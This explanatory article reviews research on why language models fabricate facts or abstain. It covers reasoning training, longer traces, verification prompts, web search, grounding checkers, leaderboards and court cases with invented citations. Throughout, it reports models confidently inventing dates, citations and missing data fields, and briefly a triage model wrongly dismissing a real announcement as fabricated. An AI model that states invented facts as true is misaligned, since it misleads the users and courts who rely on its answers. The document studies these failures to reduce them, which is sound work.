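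In one of their examples, the problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers, but leaves out information needed to work out the list. In its trace, the model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. The same model trained with some unsolvable problems noted that neither the first number nor the length of the list was given, and abstained.

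Training with unsolvable problems also raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable factual questions from 1% to 94%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 9% to 99%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematics problems, so a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would have scored just as well.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by testing released models on two sets of factual questions. Each row of the table gives one comparison, with accuracy before and after reasoning training.

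| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reward | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reward only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four tested models that were trained with both stages improved on both tests. Most of the others got worse on at least one. The imitation-only pair in the table is also in AbstentionBench, where its abstention rate fell by 20 points. Developers of leading models usually use both stages, so the worst results may not apply to those models.

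But accuracy doesn't measure willingness to abstain. Yao and colleagues also tested calibration. It improved slightly in the one model they checked that had both imitation and reward training, and got worse in the models that had only one of these stages. They report that training with only one stage also removed information about uncertainty from the models' activations, but this result needs rechecking because nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores.

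Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reach the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1, which hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their tests. In one of these tests, the model judges which of two answers is correct. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that only DeepSeek-V3 got right and found that most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from false steps in the trace. Both studies can be right, since recalling a fact and judging an answer are different tasks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the effect of full reasoning training on hallucination as debated.

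To remedy this, Li and Ng propose rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the answer. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. This would penalise a wrong date for a documented strike. But no source contradicts a sentence about a strike that never happened, so most sentences about the invented Dock Hill strike would score 0. The method would need to penalise unsupported claims to discourage such inventions.

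### Longer traces

To test the effect of length, researchers keep the model the same and change only its reasoning budget. Zhao and colleagues did this with 14 models on three sets of factual questions, telling most of them to answer only when sure. More reasoning rarely improved accuracy for long. Its effect on wrong answers varied, as these SimpleQA results show:

| Model | Change in wrong answers with more reasoning, as a share of all questions |
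|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Up more than 15 points |
| GPT-5 | Up 9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Down more than 12 points |

Most of these changes came from how often the models abstained. For GPT-OSS 20B, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions on which it had abstained at lower effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions. So a longer reasoning trace can make a model abstain more or less often, depending on the model.

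AbstentionBench reports similarly mixed results. With a larger reasoning budget, s1.1 became more accurate on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. For o1, the abstention rate on science questions showed no clear trend: it was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. GPT-OSS 20B gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA when it reasoned for longer, but Jung and Gonen found that it fabricated less about invented names at medium reasoning effort than at low. Its longer traces often ran past the token limit, which complicates the comparison. Still, SimpleQA contains only questions about real subjects, and extra reasoning might help a model doubt that a name is real even if it doesn't help the model recall an obscure date.

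Reasoning made little difference either way in tests of somewhat newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on an artificial grid world. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% to 5.0% of questions whatever its reasoning budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated on 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. The test doesn't require models to recall facts about the real world, so it doesn't show how they would answer a question about an invented strike.

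### When reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can also help a model retrieve a fact it has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered every question up to 100 times. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce the right answer at least once, in some cases nearly twice as likely.

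Part of the gain comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of the trace also helps. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly when given only the related facts from the trace, with the answer removed.

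Recalling related facts before answering works better when those facts are true. On the same questions, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. The gap persisted when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that reasoning helps most with facts that models recall poorly when answering directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that, by default, models don't use reasoning for recall as well as they could, and that reward training can improve this.

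These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues', because some reasoning can be better than none even if more of it brings little further benefit. Reasoning might recover the date of an obscure but real strike and make abstention unnecessary, but the invented strike has no date to recover. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that no amount of computation by a fixed model can add information about the answer that its weights and the question lack. Their proof concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a model using the extra computation to decide to abstain.

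### Prompts that invite abstention

A developer can also encourage abstention with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one with instructions to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence is insufficient, and to question a user whose request "makes incorrect assumptions". Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, and few of the added abstentions were on answerable questions.

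The prompt describes many of the situations that AbstentionBench tests, so it probably works better on that benchmark than elsewhere. Its warning about incorrect assumptions is most relevant to the Dock Hill question, but it helps only if the model has some indication that the strike didn't happen.

Models can also react very differently to the same instruction. When Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only if they were sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers had to drop the instruction for those two. A developer who changes models may need to rewrite and retest the prompt.

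### Checking a draft in writing

Instead of leaving the model to check itself within a single trace, a developer can make checking a separate procedure. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed an early version with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
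3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answers Chicago, so it leaves Clinton out of the revised list.

The model should answer the questions that check its draft without seeing the draft. If the draft is in the conversation, the model tends to repeat what it has already written, so mistakes pass the check. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with Llama 65B, an old model, on short biographies. An automatic checker found support for 55.9% of the claims in the original drafts. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model could see the draft while answering the questions, and to 63.7% when it answered each question separately, without the draft. Adding a step that explicitly compared the answers with the draft raised it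 to 71.4%.

The method works when a model can correctly answer separate questions about facts its draft got wrong. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, but Llama correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names. Open questions such as "Where was this person born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, true or not.

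An invented event is a harder case. If the draft dates the Dock Hill strike to March 1984, an obvious verification question is "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike begin?" This repeats the user's false premise that the strike happened. It would be better to ask whether it did, even though yes-or-no questions worked less well for Llama 65B. A developer could require a question about whether each named event happened, so that the check doesn't depend on the model generating that question unprompted.

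Even then, the model has only its own knowledge to check against. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain of verification can therefore confirm a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions about hard-to-find information, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

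## Web search and checks against sources

A search can supply a fact that a model never stored, which more reasoning can't do. It can also give the model some reason to think that nobody has written about a subject, which the model can't establish from its weights. Developers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software finds passages that seem relevant to the question, either on the web or in a company's own files, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

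A system with every external check goes through five steps. The table compares a well-documented strike with the invented one at Dock Hill.

| Step | Documented strike | Dock Hill strike |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Memory may be enough | Memory holds nothing, but the name may pass as familiar |
| Write a query | The name leads to pages about the strike | No page matches the full name |
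| Read the results | At least one page gives the date | The results are about other strikes and other places |
| Draft an answer | The model copies the date | The model reports finding no record, or takes a date from a near match |
| Compare each claim with a source | A page supports the date | No page supports it, but a careless check may accept the near match |

### Deciding whether to search

A developer can have the software search before every reply. But searching takes time and money, and some requests, such as shortening an email, don't need it, so in many products the model decides whether to search. It generates a search request the same way it generates any other text, when training has made one likely at that point. If a request is more likely when the subject seems unfamiliar, the model may never look up an invented name that it mistakes for a real one.

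Suppose users ask a model about 100 invented events. The model mistakes 20 of them for real events and, without a search, would make up a date for each. The other 80 seem unfamiliar, so it would abstain even without searching. If it searches only when an event seems unfamiliar, it will run 80 searches and prevent no fabrications. A high search rate on invented events is therefore little reassurance unless the searches include the events the model mistook for real.

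Models also have little information to use when deciding whether to search, since the signals that Xia and colleagues measured before an answer were fairly weak. Their models had no search tool, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a model that searches only when such signals indicate doubt will skip many of the searches it needs.

A developer could have the model search whenever a question names a specific event, person or paper, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether the name seems familiar. Another option, which needs fewer searches, is to ask the model first whether the thing exists and search unless the answer is a firm yes. Based on the *PhantomBench* results, this would trigger a search for nearly all invented entities with GPT-OSS 20B, but for only about half with Gemma 3 12B.

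According to Jung and Gonen, the latest consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before they answer. If they did so for every factual question, this first weak point would mostly disappear for their users, but not for anyone using the same models through other software with search switched off.

### What a search adds

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped these products abstain on invented concepts, probably because the search found no matching page. They give no counts, but the case for search is strong. A name that sounds ordinary can fool a model that has only its weights, while a search can check whether the web has a page about the strike.

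Google's FACTS benchmark, which covers real subjects, scores models separately on questions they answer from memory and questions they answer with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two scores come from different questions, so the gaps aren't purely the effect of searching. Hacks/Hackers also warns that Google designed the test and that its own model leads it, though this matters less when comparing the two scores of another company's model.

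GPT-5 also scores much higher on SimpleQA with web search than from memory. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, it got only about half of the questions right from memory. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's own answers may be wrong, so the score with search can hardly go higher.

But every SimpleQA question has a published answer. For an invented event, the model has to draw a conclusion from what the search failed to find. This is seldom easy, because search engines usually return the closest matches, even if none of them match well.

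The wording of the query also matters. If the model shortens the query to "miners' strike start date", it drops the only two words that could have exposed the problem, and the results will look like a good answer.

### When the results don't contain the answer

The second weak point is the near match, a passage that is relevant but doesn't settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, examined what models do with such passages. In the study, a set of passages is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the set sufficient.

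This definition doesn't require the answer in the passages to be true, so software can apply it while a system is running, when the right answer isn't known. Given instructions and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues first compared how often models abstained with and without passages:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
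|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The drop in abstention isn't a fault on its own, since a model should abstain less once it has the answer in front of it. But the passages were often insufficient to answer the question, as they were for 55.4% of questions in one of the three sets. In those cases, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained, especially if the question required combining several facts. Claude abstained more than the others but also got fewer right. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any extra text may make a model more confident.

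The obvious remedy is to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient. That would throw away many correct answers, because leading models were still right 35–62% of the time in those cases. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the model filled a gap in the passages from memory. So Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, using a small formula fitted to examples:

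> estimated chance of a wrong answer = σ(w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficient + b)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, the weights are fitted, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The system abstains when that probability is too high. In the better cases, the share of correct answers among those given was 2–10% higher than with confidence alone. With one model and dataset, the sufficiency label had a fitted weight of zero, so it added nothing.

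The label could matter more for the Dock Hill question than these modest gains suggest. A model that has just read three pages about 1984 may be very confident in that year, so a check based on confidence alone would let the answer through. This is a guess, because Joren and colleagues excluded the false-premise questions from the one dataset that had them.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones seem better at noticing when a source lacks the answer. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests whether models make up evidence when asked for a metric that a long document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% for avoiding this, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%.

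*Calling the AI bluff* reports a harsher result from a test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another. The firm made pairs of web pages that were identical except that one was missing the row with the answer. Both pages also had a decoy. If the task was to find the author, for instance, the page without the answer might name only the fact-checker. A near match from a web search can mislead a model in much the same way.

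Sixteen models read the pages in September 2026. With no instruction about missing values, they filled in 70.7% of the absent fields. When the prompt said to leave such fields empty and added "Do not guess", the figure fell to 20.2%. Some individual results on the pages with a missing field:

| Model | Made-up fields without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
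| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

The firm ran each model only once on a few dozen pages, so small differences could be chance, but the effect of the instruction is too large for that. Part of the effect may be that the models didn't know they could leave a field empty, which is less worrying than being unable to notice that a value was missing. The scores cover only pages where the value was missing, so it isn't clear how many correct values the models left out because of the instruction. Paid services for extracting web data did no better than the weaker models. One, Firecrawl, made up 24 of 36 fields despite the instruction.

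### How a checker compares a claim with a source

Even if the model takes the wrong date from a page, a verifier can still stop it. A typical one, called a grounding checker, works like this:

1. Split the draft into short claims.
2. Find the passage that the draft cites for each claim, or the passages most similar to it.
3. Give each pair a score, often between 0 and 1, for how well the passage supports the claim.
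4. Remove or flag any claim that scores below a cut-off.

The score usually reflects entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Suppose the passage reads "The national miners' strike began in March 1984." This doesn't entail "The Dock Hill miners' strike began in March 1984", so a good checker would reject the second claim. But if the first step shortens that claim to "The strike began in March 1984", the passage seems to support it and the false date gets through. Each claim therefore has to make sense on its own, with the full name in it.

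Entailment and sufficiency checks aren't interchangeable. An entailment checker needs an answer to examine, so it runs after the draft, while a sufficiency check can run before the model writes anything. On Joren and colleagues' 115 cases, an older entailment model given the correct answers judged sufficiency correctly 82.6% of the time, about ten percentage points below Gemini, which didn't have the answers. The entailment model was rarely wrong when it marked passages as sufficient, but it missed about a quarter of the sufficient ones.

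Fan and colleagues built a more thorough checker to grade the answers in HalluHard. For each claim, a language model writes search queries for up to five rounds, deciding after each round whether it has enough evidence. The checker can open whole web pages and PDFs, and it picks out up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then judges whether the cited work exists as described and, separately, whether it supports the claim.

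They compared this with SAFE, a widely used checker that reads only the short extracts on a search results page. These extracts rarely include a sentence from deep inside a paper, so SAFE can reject a true claim or accept a false one. The table shows each checker's agreement with the consensus of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims.

| Checker | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
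|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

This evidence suggests that checking whether a source exists is nearly solved. Checking whether it supports the claim is harder, even for people. The two best checkers differed by only about four claims on this second task, so the difference may be due to chance. Fan and colleagues' version costs about a third as much as the OpenAI one, which is a more practical reason to prefer it. The students needed about ten hours to check ten answers, and few users will spend that long.

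Companies also use such checkers to rank models. Vectara has used one called HHEM since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company developed a second, FaithJudge, because existing detection methods had limitations. FaithJudge uses a language model to judge answers, guided by examples that people have labelled.

A checker that requires a source for every sentence can remove correct replies about invented subjects. "There was no miners' strike at Dock Hill" is very probably true, but no page supports it, because people don't write pages about strikes that didn't happen. The checker would therefore remove it, just as it would remove a made-up date for the strike. "I searched and found no record of it" is safer, because the software can confirm it from its own search log.

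### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard tests whether models can back up long answers. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A language model playing the user adds two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the prompts require citations for factual claims. In coding, where citations are rare, the grader checks instead for packages and functions that don't exist.

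Fan and colleagues could test only two models both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

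In these rates, a claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong or the cited source doesn't support it, so they include true statements with bad citations. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is very hard. For coding, the rate is the percentage of replies with at least one invented item, so the average combines percentages of claims with percentages of replies. Both companies have since released newer models.

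Search brings a large improvement in research and medicine, but its effect is uneven elsewhere. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, and Claude did slightly worse on coding. The models had access to search in these runs under the companies' default settings, but they may not have used it well, or at all.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately.

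| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references, but about 23% of Claude's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's still cited a real source that didn't support them (the overall rates minus the first column). For example, one claim correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers chose questions whose answers shouldn't change. A user who clicks the link finds a real paper on the right subject and may well not check whether it supports the claim.

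The two models may differ partly because they cited different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, but the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and match.

Follow-up questions add another risk. In legal conversations, the rates rose with each turn. In coding conversations they fell, probably because the requests became narrower. Across models and subjects, 3–20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared in later replies. If the first reply accepts the Dock Hill strike, a follow-up question about how many miners took part will rest on a false premise from the user and another from the model.

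### Where search helps least

HalluHard's main questions are about real subjects, but Fan and colleagues also ran a small experiment with invented ones. They asked models short questions about made-up artworks and papers, and the same questions about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often about the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to encourage a guess but too little to get it right.

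This is compatible with the correlation Jung and Gonen found between invented and rare names, because a correlation doesn't require equal abstention rates. Also, Fan and colleagues' invented items were entirely fictitious, not recombined from real names.

Search doesn't fully solve the problem of rare subjects. Jung and Gonen point out that a search for a rare term may return a few pages, and the model, which learned little about the term in training, may then fabricate the rest. For example, a search for a real strike might find one paragraph in a county history. The paragraph confirms that the strike happened, which removes the model's best reason to abstain, but it may not include the start date.

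They also expect search to work less well outside English. If few pages exist in a language, a search for something real can return as little as a search for something invented, and a model that has learned to abstain when it finds nothing will decline a question it should have answered. Some systems can't search at all because of privacy, security or cost. Jung and Gonen note that these are often the systems where mistakes matter most, in fields such as health and national security.

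A more basic limit is that the pages a search finds may repeat a fabrication. Suppose someone publishes an AI-written article that dates the Dock Hill strike to March 1984. The search finds the article, the passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, the model copies the date accurately, and the grounding checker confirms that the source supports it. Every step has worked as designed, but the answer is still false because the checker only compares the claim with the page and doesn't test whether the page is true.

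Something similar has already happened with software packages. Churilov found invented package names that had been registered, so a program that checks whether a package exists would now accept them. Requiring two independent sources would help in the case of the strike, provided the second article wasn't copied from the first.

### Real events that look invented

A model can also reject something true. An event that happened after its training text ended is missing from its weights, just as an invented event is, and an unusual event may seem especially unlikely.

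*We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 at Workloft, a small firm that uses an AI model to filter the morning's news. The filter picked out Anthropic's announcement of a shared standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. According to the announcement, the standard had cut the time needed to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. A second round of triage marked the story as a probable hallucination, partly because that detail seemed too odd to be real. Opening Anthropic's page showed that the announcement was genuine.

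This is one firm's account of one mistake, so it can't show how common the error is. It is also unclear how much of the judgment was a model's. Churchill presents the mistake as the kind language models make, but writes that "we" made the judgment. The explanation is still plausible, because abstention training that teaches a model to doubt unfamiliar events also teaches it to doubt recent ones.

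A model can limit the damage by replying "I'm not aware of that announcement", which would have been accurate even before anyone opened the page, instead of "that announcement is made up", which was false. Searching corrects the mistake only if the model runs the search and then relies on the page rather than its initial doubt. Searching also works poorly in the first minutes after an event, because a real strike that has just begun may have no more pages about it than the invented one at Dock Hill.

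## How often current models fabricate or abstain

Published tests of language models usually cover older models than the ones people use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared models, and the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Leaderboards are more current because their operators keep adding new models. The most useful one for measuring abstention is AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025.

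### What AA-Omniscience measures

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, according to the research paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test is meant to measure what a model has stored, which matters even if the model can search. In an example from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model that doesn't know that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol in AI might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

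The test has three measures:

> accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
>
> hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)
>
> net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

If the hallucination rate were measured as a share of all questions, a model could lower it by learning more facts, even if it still guessed at the rest.

However, the rate is easy to misread. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest that Artificial Analysis had recorded until then, and a hallucination rate of 86%. As the newsletter writer karozieminski pointed out, this doesn't mean that 86% of its answers were wrong:

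> not answered correctly: 100% − 57% = 43%
>
> wrong: 86% × 43% = 37%
>
> abstained or partly answered: 43% − 37% = 6%

GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on more than a third of the questions and abstained on very few. Its net score comes to about 20.

Each model's rate also comes from a different set of questions, the ones that model did not answer correctly. For a model that knows a lot, these are the hardest questions in the test, so two models with the same rate may have guessed at questions of very different difficulty.

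### Current scores

When the test launched, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A year later, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. In October 2026 the firm switched to version 1.1, which is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the switch can't explain the rise.

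The two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that it got 12% of the questions wrong and abstained on, or only partly answered, another 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. These results are for its maximum reasoning effort. Two settings lower, its accuracy was 77% and its net score 64, so the extra reasoning made little difference to how often it was wrong.

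Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Google had not yet released the model when Voss wrote in mid-November. Voss describes Carbon as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, which repeats the misreading of GPT-5.5's score. The 4.2% applies only to the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, which were at most 55% of the total, so Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

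Its accuracy can't be much above 66% either. Fable 5.2 holds the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of the three is 64. With a higher accuracy, Carbon would have overtaken it. These limits are enough to compare the models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Correct, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
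| GPT-5.5 (original test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 4% | 95–98% |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 did and gives wrong answers about a third as often. Yet when it lacks the right answer, it still guesses more often than it abstains. Carbon nearly always abstains in that situation, but it leaves at least a third of all the questions without a full answer.

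Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is a low penalty if the question is about something like a drug dose. The next table shows the scores with higher penalties.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 43 to 64 |
| 3 | 43 | 38 to 62 |
| 9 | −29 | 24 to 53 |

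At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score lower than a program that always answered "I don't know", while Carbon would still score well above zero. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if its prompt had stated the higher penalty. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested usually abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher penalty.

### Low rates in small models

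Some of the models with the lowest hallucination rates have very little factual knowledge. The small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. In September 2026, on the previous version, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at that time, at 67%. The launch results showed a similar split among Anthropic's models. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model (the announcement gives both 26% and 28%), while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 48%.

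Knowing facts and abstaining when they are missing are separate abilities, and a developer can improve one without the other. But a low fabrication rate doesn't prove good judgement, because the formula doesn't penalize a model for abstaining too often. MiniCPM5-1B, for example, may simply decline nearly every question.

Carbon can't be doing the same, because it answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. But it may still decline many questions it could have answered. Running it again with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, could show whether it does.

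There is little sign that developers trained their models on the test, although Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost identical.

A more serious limitation for invented names is that these questions, like SimpleQA's, are about real things. Carbon's low rate should carry over to invented names if it comes from a general reluctance to answer, but it may not if it comes from an accurate sense of which facts Carbon has stored, because an invented name can seem familiar. We therefore can't use Carbon's rate of 4% to estimate how often it would give a date for the Dock Hill miners' strike.

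### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic also tests its models on factual questions without search and publishes the results in its system cards. One of these tests, 100Q-Hard, consists of difficult questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly in April 2026 and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The hallucination rate is therefore 68% by Artificial Analysis' formula.

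The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 39.2%. If the test has only about 100 questions, as its name suggests, the gap between those two could easily be chance, but the improvement in Mythos Preview is too large for that. Mythos Preview improved in knowledge, but it still gave about twice as many wrong answers as "unsure" ones.

Anthropic writes this test and grades its own models on it, so outsiders can't check the questions. The system card also reports AA-Omniscience results, which outsiders can compare with those published by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic has released several stronger models since April, so these figures are better as a baseline than as a description of what Claude does now.

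### The same questions every day

The chatbots people use may add a search tool and instructions that a test of the bare model leaves out. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, rather than another model, scored the answers for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

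Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases, an answer changed from one day to the next, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer to a question.

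Neither of the two common errors involves an invented name. An outdated benefit rate was once correct, but someone applying for the benefit still gets a wrong figure, stated confidently. A model's check for unfamiliar names wouldn't catch this error, because the benefit is real and well known.

Asking the same questions daily can reveal inconsistency that a user who asks once would never notice. But Full Fact used only 22 questions over ten weeks, and chose ones about public life in the UK, so its findings can't be used to estimate a general fabrication rate.

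### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers after they filed at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which combines an ordinary surname with a real airline. *PhantomBench* similarly builds its names from familiar parts. When the other side challenged the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more false citations.

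Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions from around the world. A decision must normally find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material, though the database includes a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Invented citations are the most common problem, but false quotations and misdescribed real cases also count.

The table shows the total on four dates. The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database, the legal data company Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

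| Date | Cases in the database | Added per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 37 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 35 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 24 |

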